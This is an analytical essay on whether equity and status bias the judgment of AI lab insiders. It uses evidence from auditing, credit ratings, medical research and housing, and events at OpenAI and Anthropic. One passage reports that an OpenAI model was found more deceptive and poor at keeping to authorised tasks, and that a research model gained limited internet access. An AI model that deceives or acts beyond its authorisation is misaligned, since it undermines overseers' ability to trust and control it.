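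Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that rating agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, compared with agencies that charged investors. The companies they rated more generously also went on to earn higher profits. Bonsall's explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. On his reading, S&P's ratings rose because it had learned more about the companies, not because it was biased.

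Both explanations could be partly right. Private information probably matters most for risky borrowers, so Bonsall can explain why ratings rose for lower-quality bonds. He has more difficulty explaining why they rose with the expected fee, unless the companies that paid more also told the agency more. A judge who depends on a company may be both more biased and better informed than one who doesn't, and higher ratings alone can't show which effect is larger.

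Two other studies cited by Duflo and colleagues point more clearly towards bias. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a larger gap between their ratings when the first agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans and other debts, sold in slices) more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Better access to information is less likely to explain a difference between teams at the same company, although the monitoring team may have had the advantage of judging later.

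Moody's later sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. After the financial crisis, some Moody's employees testified that the culture had changed once the company went public, and that managers had pushed staff to think about revenue and market share. They were speaking with hindsight, and many people blamed the rating agencies for the crisis, so their testimony deserves only modest weight.

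Credit ratings wouldn't necessarily be neutral if investors paid for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants who rated companies for a paying investor leaned towards the rating that suited the investor's position. They leaned less when the company's own investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. An outside evaluator of AI labs could have the same problem if its funders wanted a particular answer.

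### Stock options and silence

Lab insiders own shares, so employees with stock options are a closer parallel to them than auditors and rating agencies, which earn fees. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options at companies accused of misstating their accounts. Misstated accounts usually inflate the share price, so employees who hold options stand to gain for as long as nobody exposes the problem.

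The study covers 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to a summary by Posner (2016). During the misreporting, these companies gave rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, up from 2.17% beforehand. A comparison group granted 1.62%. Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did.

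Rank-and-file employees held options, including those from earlier years, on 6.14% of the shares at companies without a whistleblower and 3.47% at companies with one. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 such employees, the difference would cover about $5,300 worth of shares per person, and the options would be worth less than that because employees must pay to use them. If options on this scale do keep people quiet, it takes far less than a fortune to do so. The average Anthropic employee holds shares worth thousands of times that $5,300.

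That condition is very uncertain, however. Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial because they can't see why any employee spoke up or stayed silent. In a discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan (2016) agreed and found the evidence "puzzling in several respects".

The comparison of a company's option grants before and during the misreporting is more persuasive than the whistleblowing figures, because it removes lasting differences between companies, such as industry. However, a company that is faking good results might grant more options simply to look successful. The whistleblowing figures compare different companies, and those that granted more options may also have hidden the misconduct better or had staff who knew less about the accounts.

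Even if the options did keep employees quiet, they may not have changed what anyone believed. An employee can know that the accounts are false and decide that reporting them isn't worth losing a job and a windfall. The study is therefore a reason to worry about what AI lab insiders will say in public, but it gives much less reason to think that they deceive themselves.

Retirement savings are better evidence of what employees believe, because those who invest them in their employer's shares are betting their own money on the company. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) examined the choices of 94,191 people in American workplace pension plans. It confirmed Shlomo Benartzi's earlier finding that employees put more of their savings into company shares after those shares have done well.

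This looks sincere, and it is risky, since employees can lose both their jobs and their savings if the company fails. But it doesn't show that owning shares distorted anyone's judgment, because investors with no connection to a company also chase rising prices. Anthropic's shares have risen enormously in value. It would be natural for staff who own them to treat that rise as proof that the company's leaders have good judgment, even though a share price doesn't measure whether the company makes a catastrophe less likely.

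### Research that companies pay for

Medicine has the most evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues published by Cochrane, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of company-sponsored ones would.

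Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They found no more of the usual signs of a badly run study, such as dropping inconvenient outcomes, in company-sponsored research than in other research. Company-sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

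Doctors who think critics exaggerate the harm of industry funding can point to that result and to how companies choose what to fund. A company is more likely to pay for a large trial when earlier work suggests the drug will succeed, so its trials should turn out well more often even if everyone who runs them is impartial. The review's claim that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results goes further than a comparison like this allows.

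One of their findings is harder to explain this way. In six papers that looked at the question, company-sponsored studies reached conclusions that matched their own results 0.83 times as often as other studies did. Choosing promising drugs would improve the results, but it wouldn't make authors describe those results less faithfully. This fits the psychological finding that people have more room to believe what they want when a question is vague, because interpreting a trial's numbers is less clear-cut than reporting them.

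A lab's safety research could have a similar problem. An outside reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of the experiments, but the company would still have chosen which ones to run and how to describe them. Whether the lab reduces the risk of catastrophe is even more open to interpretation than the conclusion of a drug trial report.

Reviews of passive smoking are the most extreme example. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and people with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39. After accounting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review, the paper found that industry ties were the only factor that predicted a conclusion of "not harmful".

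The estimated odds ratio was 88.4. If 10% of unaffiliated authors called passive smoking harmless, that ratio would imply that about 91% of affiliated authors did, making them about nine times as likely to do so, not 88 times. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477.

*The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) brought together 16 meta-analyses and found that passive smoking significantly raises the risk of eleven diseases or health problems. The reviews that called it "harmless" were therefore wrong, including the other ten, whose writers had no known tie to the industry, so people can make this mistake without having a stake.

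Barnes and Bero's figures can't separate authors whom money persuaded from authors whom the industry chose because they already agreed, so the odds ratio doesn't measure how far money changes minds. Tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the danger, and their lawyers helped decide which research went ahead. Some of the authors would probably have written the same review unpaid. A member of the public choosing which review to trust could ignore this difference, because affiliated authors were a poor guide either way, but it matters for the claim that stakes distort judgment.

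### Mortgage managers who bought houses

After the financial crisis, many people assumed that bankers had sold mortgage investments knowing the American housing market would collapse. We can't tell from public statements whether this is true. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on the company's mortgage deals, but he had reason to say so whatever he thought.

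*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked instead at what people in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages into investments, did with their own homes. It compared 400 mid-level securitisation managers, mostly drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, with 400 analysts who covered companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%.

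The managers increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. If they had seen the crash coming, they should have sold houses, or at least stopped buying them. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers, and managers at firms whose shares collapsed did particularly badly.

Large bonuses might explain some of the buying, although the analysts worked for similar firms and also had good years. The managers sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected house prices and their own incomes not to fall. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, such as by shorting the shares of housebuilders. The purchases also don't show what the managers thought about subprime loans (mortgages for people with poor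 credit), because the managers weren't subprime borrowers themselves.

Even so, this is good evidence that people at the centre of an industry can sincerely believe a mistaken story about it. It also weakens the common defence that lab insiders must be judging carefully because a catastrophe would kill them too. The managers had a strong personal reason to be right about house prices, and got much quicker feedback than anyone gets about AI risk, but they still bought at the wrong time.

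The study doesn't show that the managers' pay caused the mistake. Cheng and colleagues say that badly designed incentives may have distorted the managers' beliefs, but that their tests can't distinguish this from other causes. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to work in mortgages. Others may have picked up their optimism from colleagues. Even a perfectly rational person might not have been able to identify the bubble with the information available, although that wouldn't explain why the managers did worse than people who knew less.

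In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did with theirs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to consult well-informed outsiders, but property lawyers also earn more in a housing boom, so the comparison can't show how a knowledgeable person with nothing to gain would have done.

### How far other professions are a guide

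Researchers tend to study professions in which somebody already suspects a problem. Before the Gujarat trial began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. The tobacco industry was not a typical sponsor of research either. The effects in these cases are therefore probably larger than in an average profession, and the 80% fall in false passes and the odds ratio of 88 are not reliable forecasts for AI labs.

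A Gujarat auditor risked losing a client worth a few hundred dollars a year, while many Anthropic employees hold millions of dollars in shares. None of these studies shows how bias grows with the amount of money at stake. Lab insiders could be much more biased than the auditors because they have more to lose, or less biased because many of them took the job out of concern about the risks.

It is also much easier to check a pollution reading than to check whether a lab makes the world safer. Here are some questions that people at a lab might have to answer, with the closest case from another profession:

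| Question at a lab | Closest case | Can anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model pass a safety test? | Pollution readings | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Does a safety paper's conclusion follow from its results? | Drug trials | Mostly, if other researchers can see the data |
| Is the company hiding a serious problem? | Misstated accounts | Often, once someone provides the documents |
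| Does the lab make a catastrophe less likely? | The managers' view of the housing market | Not directly, and perhaps never |

The best evidence of bias is about questions like the first, while the critics' argument is mainly about the last. The housing market is only a loose parallel for the last question, because falling prices showed within about three years that the managers were wrong.

Someone who lies about a pollution reading has to invent a number, but someone can overestimate a lab's benefits without saying anything they know to be false. This makes outright fraud a less likely explanation for what insiders say about their lab's overall effect, and sincere bias a more likely one. Much of the problem in Gujarat was fraud, so the large effects there are weak evidence of how strong sincere bias would be.

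Hiring qualified people and threatening to punish them for dishonesty may not be enough to keep their reports accurate, a lesson that carries over fairly well to AI labs. Gujarat's auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Auditors falsely passed 29% of readings while these rules were in force. A lab that points to the quality of its staff and its written safety policies offers similar reassurance. It would be more convincing if outsiders regularly repeated the lab's tests and published the results.

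Repeating tests can't settle whether the lab reduces the risk of catastrophe, but it can help check some of the guesses behind that claim. If an employee believes that rivals copy her company's precautions, for example, an outsider can check which rivals adopted a precaution, when, and whether they had already planned to. The findings would leave her less room to argue about what those rivals would have done on their own, though they wouldn't settle the question.

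## Do insiders' statements and choices show the distortion?

Studies of auditors and bankers can't establish whether money and status have distorted judgment at the AI labs. These stakes may have distorted what insiders believe, or the labs may mostly have attracted people who already believed in their work. Insiders may also be right, because they have seen good evidence that outsiders haven't.

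On any of these explanations, insiders would think better of their labs than outsiders do, so that gap alone is no help. Other comparisons would be more useful:

| Comparison | If stakes distort belief | If believers choose to join | If insiders have better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person before and after joining | Grows more favourable | Was favourable already | Grows more favourable |
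| Colleagues with large and small holdings | Those with more shares are more favourable | No difference | No difference |
| People who sell their shares or leave | May grow less favourable | No change | No change |
| Outsiders who see the same evidence | Stay unconvinced | Stay unconvinced | Come round |

The best test is probably to compare the views of teammates with larger and smaller holdings, because they see much the same evidence. They would need to have joined at about the same time, since the earliest employees own the most and probably also believed most strongly in the work. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any frontier lab.

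### Surveys that split experts by employer

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 people who had recently written for or presented at AI conferences. Among those working at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working at private companies.

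Company and university experts were much closer in their views of AI in general. About 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 80% and 75%, respectively, expected to benefit personally. The widest gap, 21 percentage points, was on whether to trust companies, the question where company employees have the most reason to think well of themselves.

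Selection could explain that gap just as easily. Applying Pew's percentages to the whole sample implies that about a third of the experts with some confidence in companies worked at one, compared with about a sixth of those with little or none. If experts who already trusted companies were twice as likely to take jobs at them, the gap would appear without anyone changing their mind.

Pew's "private company" group could include people at banks or small software firms as well as AI labs. Only 12% of the people contacted took part, and 40% of those who did were students. Some of these students may have been hoping for a job at a lab, so the university group may have had stakes too.

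Other surveys come closer to the frontier labs but have similar problems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical than lab staff that AI would rapidly improve itself. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had left one, far too few to show whether people's views change when they leave. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorted 111 experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. These categories don't separate people by their stake in the labs, since a safety researcher might own millions of dollars in a lab's shares or work for a charity that wants the lab closed.

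The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. According to its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), industry professionals' forecasts didn't differ systematically from those of economists, computer scientists or policy professionals, but the typical expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier companies did. That might mean distortion grows with the size of the stake. It might also mean leaders talk up progress to investors and recruits, whereas panel members have no audience to please.

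### What Anthropic's staff expect

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put many of the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the number of staff who answered at 1,334, about a quarter of the company.

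Sacher and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, think staff and the public have had different experiences of AI rather than holding different theories about the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less.

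That reading is plausible, since employees use better models and use them more. But high expectations also support the share price, and comparing staff with the general public can't separate the two influences. Outside experts make a better comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happened this century. That is much harder than doing most of one engineer's work, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict.

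The same panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. If insiders had been right about capabilities, we would expect outsiders to move toward their view as evidence arrived, so insiders' optimism about capabilities may come more from good information than from owning shares.

AI lab insiders don't seem to play down the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is at least as high, although he wasn't answering the same question. But a founder who wants to believe that his company makes the world safer only needs to believe that its presence reduces the danger. He has no need to deny the danger itself, because the case for a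 careful lab depends on it.

None of these surveys measures that belief. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treated employees of AI companies as a separate group, but asked about the economy. A lab could ask its staff every few months whether its work lowers the risk of catastrophe, and compare the answers of people who have sold their shares with those of people who have kept them. For now, the remaining evidence is what particular people and companies have done.

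### The letter from OpenAI's staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Altman returned on 21 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Staff had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Critics see the employees' letter as proof that they were protecting their fortunes from a board whose legal duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders.

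But employees without shares might well have signed the letter too. The board had given almost no explanation, the company seemed about to collapse, and Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, signed. If everyone who refused was among the newest quarter of staff, nearly two-thirds of that quarter would still have signed. This doesn't rule out money or status as a motive, because new employees also had equity to look forward to, and few people would want to be the only one on their team who hadn't signed.

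One passage hints at how staff saw the mission. The signers complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They treated this as absurd. Yet OpenAI's mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and closing the company could serve that aim in some circumstances. People who had come to equate the company with its mission would find that hard to see. The signers might also have thought, reasonably, that nobody had shown that those circumstances existed.

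The letter is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI's employees believed. It is better evidence of who held power, because staff and investors with large stakes overruled a board whose members mostly had none.

### Equity as the price of silence

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose even their vested equity. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

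Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He expected his refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Promises not to criticise a former employer are common in severance agreements. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the clause that allowed it to do so an embarrassment and said he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. The company released former staff from the terms and said it wouldn't take back their shares. Anthropic had also put promises not to criticise the company in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 one of its founders said it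 would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

OpenAI's exit terms are strong evidence that equity affected what people said. Suppose 40 people who left OpenAI thought it was dangerous, and 35 of them signed and kept quiet. An outsider would have counted only five public critics. But the people who signed still knew what they thought, so the terms aren't evidence of whether money had changed their beliefs.

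Kokotajlo reached an unwelcome conclusion about a company in which he held most of his wealth. A large financial stake therefore doesn't always prevent such conclusions, though we can't infer from one person how often it does.

### Greg Brockman's journal

Private writing is usually better evidence of a person's motives than public statements. In August 2017, while OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit company, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Elon Musk's lawyers read from the journal in 2026, at the trial of his 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying the nonprofit he had founded with them. On the stand that May, Brockman agreed that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money of his own, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site.

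When Musk's lawyer asked, Brockman conceded that he hadn't given back the other $29 billion. He explained the journal entry by saying that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), he also testified that pay was "secondary to the mission", and that when he received his stake in 2018 there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed commercially. He pointed out that the nonprofit had gained too, with a holding worth as much as $200 billion.

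Brockman's journal shows that money was on his mind when he made a decision about the mission, but not that he would have decided differently without it. He may have chosen a company structure with his own fortune in mind. It may also be that anyone planning years of work thinks about what they might earn, and that opposing lawyers picked the worst lines from a long private record. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman gives another reason for the change, that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build the technology.

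The journal is weak evidence of self-deception in particular. In another entry, Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about wanting to go ahead without him. Brockman saw the case against himself quite clearly, whereas someone blinded by his interests would have found a reason why Musk was wrong. That looks more like an ordinary conflict between interest and principle. His entries also concern what he owed Musk and how to organise OpenAI, not whether its work would make a catastrophe less likely, which a verdict for either side couldn't have settled.

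Musk also had a stake, since he owned a rival AI company. His expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified that the enormous sums involved could make safety a secondary consideration for companies in the race. Under cross-examination, Russell said this applied to Musk too if Musk's company Tesla was trying to build human-level AI.

### Jacob Coxon leaves before vesting

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had been there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the site. Other researchers have resigned over safety after years at their labs, presumably with their shares already vested.

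Coxon's own account only partly supports the argument critics can make that he saw the danger clearly because he gave up the money before it had time to affect him. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals. He worried that a company under pressure to race would later "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. Colleagues who had seen the same things could honestly disagree with that forecast.

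He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. How that would influence him is hard to say, because harm to Anthropic might help OpenAI, but a public panic about AI could lower the value of both. His post drew over 115 million views, so resigning also gave him far more standing than most four-month employees have. He deserves some extra credibility for giving up the shares, but less than if he had nothing to gain.

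His most useful evidence is his description of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify continuing the work. Exaggerating the recklessness of rivals makes a lab look more beneficial, so motivated reasoning would do the most damage here. But one man's impression after four months can't show that the fear is excessive, or that money causes it. Loyalty to colleagues could also cause it, and some rivals may be reckless.

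### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to stop training more powerful models, alone if necessary, whenever its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. In February 2026, when investors valued the company many times more highly, it dropped the promise to pause alone.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, but most had not. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and it set out stricter measures that it thought the whole industry should take together.

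This may well be right, and a company should change a plan that isn't working rather than keep a harmful promise for the sake of consistency. But Anthropic already had several rivals in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. The biggest change since then was the cost of keeping the promise, which was small while dangerous models were years away and much larger once stopping could mean giving up billions in revenue. If money were distorting the leaders' judgment, we would expect them to find the argument persuasive at about the time the promise began to constrain the company.

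An earlier example is less certain. Several early supporters, including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of what AI can do. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push that frontier forward. Some employees said holding back had been a strategic priority at the time but never a formal commitment. If so, the supporters misunderstood, but the ambiguity helped a young company that needed their money and goodwill.

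In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the abandoned promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The company has failed to persuade many informed people, but a petition can't show what a typical expert thinks.

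OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies have different founders and cultures, and their leaders have long distrusted each other, yet they made much the same argument. This suggests that competition is the main cause. Equity could still contribute, because losing a race would lower the value of everyone's shares, but a company owned entirely by its most anxious researchers would face much of the same pressure.

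### Decisions that cost the labs money

Financial stakes do not always prevail, since labs held back products for safety reasons several times in 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

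Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took that as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to start restricting releases.

These decisions had commercial benefits as well as costs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, which would put off business customers as well as safety researchers. OpenAI released a successor in November. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when another might have brought in regulators. Withholding a model because it is too powerful can also be good publicity. Even so, an organisation that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would probably have explained away the test results.

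They would have been hard to explain away, though, which limits what these cases show about bias. People have the least room to believe what they want when the evidence is as definite as whether a model got onto the internet, so even a company with badly biased leaders might have paused. Whether a unilateral pause would make the world safer is far more open to interpretation, and on that question both Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards the answer that suited them commercially. So the record gives some reason to trust labs when a test plainly fails, but less reason to trust their general arguments for carrying on.

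It is much weaker evidence about individuals. A company can grow less cautious without anyone's judgment being distorted if its most worried employees leave. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees doubt that its work lowers the risk, and each year 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others resign. Leaving new hires aside, the doubters' share falls from 20% to just over 10% in three years. Rapid hiring can have a similar effect. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. An employee who joined in 2021 and still believes in the company may have reasoned well throughout, but now work with colleagues who give her far fewer reasons to reconsider.

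## Is a person's stake a reason to doubt what they believe?

A common answer to the critics is that their argument is an ad hominem, which attacks the person instead of addressing what the person said. Suppose a founder with $20 billion in shares argues that if one company pauses, less careful companies will take the lead. Whether he is right about that doesn't depend on his shares.

That answer works for arguments but not for testimony. Anyone able to check an argument's premises and reasoning can ignore who is making it. With testimony, listeners have only the speaker's word, so anything that makes the speaker less reliable is relevant to how much weight that word deserves.

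Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for judging whether a personal attack is fair. Two of them apply to the labs. One is whether the speaker's case depends on their credibility. The other is whether the critic only questions that credibility or also concludes that the speaker is wrong. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers that the parent smokes too. The child has reason to question the parent's sincerity, but if the parent has evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, that evidence is as good as it would be from anyone else.

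### Which parts of the insiders' case rest on trust

Much of the insiders' public case consists of arguments that outsiders can examine. Anyone can check the claim that rivals would build the same technology anyway, because the rivals' products and many of their plans are public. Anyone can also examine Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause alone. The company accepted those reasons as the promise was becoming expensive, so they deserve careful scrutiny, but the timing doesn't make them weaker.

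Outsiders have to take other parts of an insider's testimony on trust. She might say that the company's leaders would really stop if a model looked dangerous, that managers listen to staff who object, or that researchers at rival labs privately admire the company's precautions. The most important part is her overall judgment that the lab does more good than harm. Even if she tells listeners every consideration behind it, they may still be unable to check how she weighed them.

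In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He separates exoteric claims, which a layperson can check, from esoteric ones, which only a specialist can. An argument with esoteric premises is partly testimony, because the layperson has to accept those premises on the expert's word. If a lab announces that its model passed a safety test and publishes nothing else, readers have to trust the lab until other people can repeat the test.

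Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best guide, because some esoteric claims become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. The claim that a lab has lowered the risk of catastrophe will never become that easy to check, so listeners have to rely on weaker evidence of a speaker's reliability. The speaker's interests are among the easiest such evidence to find.

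A stake is also somewhat relevant to arguments, because the speaker chooses what to include. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, gives the example of a juror who discounts an expert witness because a lawyer picked that witness to help one side, even though the juror has no reason to think the witness is biased. An insider who chooses which considerations to mention is in the lawyer's position. Everything she says may be true, but she may have omitted inconvenient facts, so a listener who knows about her stake should look harder for what she left out.

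A fair point about someone's interests can be taken too far. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine Wilma, a director of a coal company, who says that reports on acid rain greatly exaggerate the problem. Bob points out that she works in coal. Krabbe and Walton think this is a useful contribution, especially if she hadn't mentioned it herself. But if Wilma had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for working in coal, so she would be open to attack whichever view she took.

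Lab employees are in much the same position. When they defend the lab, critics mention their shares, and when they call the technology dangerous, critics ask why they are building it. Krabbe and Walton would let Bob's remark shift the burden of proof onto Wilma, but also let her meet it, for example by citing an independent agency's findings. An insider who can offer only further assurances hasn't met that burden.

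Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. For example, someone who has just read about a founder's $20 billion may find his argument about rivals less convincing without being able to name a flaw in it.

### How far to discount a statement

Imagine 200 labs, of which 100 lower the risk of catastrophe and 100 raise it. A listener doesn't know which kind of lab she is dealing with, so she starts with a 50% belief that it lowers the risk. One insider at each lab, with no stake in the answer, says whether their work lowers the risk. At the labs that lower it, 90 of the 100 insiders say it does. At the labs that raise it, 30 of the 100 say the same by honest mistake. Of the 120 insiders who say their work lowers the risk, 90 are right, so hearing this from one of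 them should raise the listener's belief to 75%.

Now give every insider a large stake. At the labs that lower the risk, 95 say "net positive", but so do 80 at the labs that raise it. Only 95 of those 175 insiders are right, and her belief reaches just 54%. The remaining insiders in each case say that their lab does harm:

| Insider and statement | At 100 labs that lower the risk | At 100 labs that raise it | Chance the statement is true |
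|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, "net positive" | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| No stake, "harmful" | 10 | 70 | 88% |
| Large stake, "net positive" | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Large stake, "harmful" | 5 | 20 | 80% |

The listener multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often people make the statement when it is true than when it is false. For "net positive", the ratio is 3 without a stake (90 divided by 30) and about 1.2 with one. If she had started at 20%, the insider without a stake would have moved her to 43% and the insider with one to 23%.

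Discounting a report is different from treating it as evidence for the opposite. Suppose a listener starts at 50%, hears an insider call the lab "net positive", assumes the insider has no stake, and moves to 75%. She then learns that the insider owns shares and drops to 54%. The drop only reverses most of an increase that rested on her mistaken assumption, though it can feel like evidence against the lab. She has no reason to go below 50% unless insiders are more likely to say "net positive" at harmful labs than at helpful ones, and a stake alone doesn't make them so. A critic who proves that every Anthropic employee is biased has therefore returned an undecided listener to roughly where she began, and still needs evidence about the company to persuade her that it does harm.

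These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for AI labs. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This looks like the pattern in the table, but the two percentages don't show how often company-funded reports favoured drugs that worked and how often they favoured drugs that didn't, which a listener would need to know.

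The result depends most on how often insiders with a stake say "net positive" at labs that do harm. If 40 in 100 said it rather than 80, the listener's belief would reach 70%. The debating tournaments, where taking a side shifted beliefs by only a few percentage points, might suggest the lower figure. But the absence of doubters who turned the job down, left or kept quiet could raise the figure to 80 even if nobody's judgment were badly distorted. A listener, unlike an insider examining her own mind, doesn't need to know whether distorted judgment or missing doubters raised the figure.

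At 54%, the listener has learned very little from the insider's verdict. This gives some support to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors that questions whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified view by assessing the experts instead of the issue.

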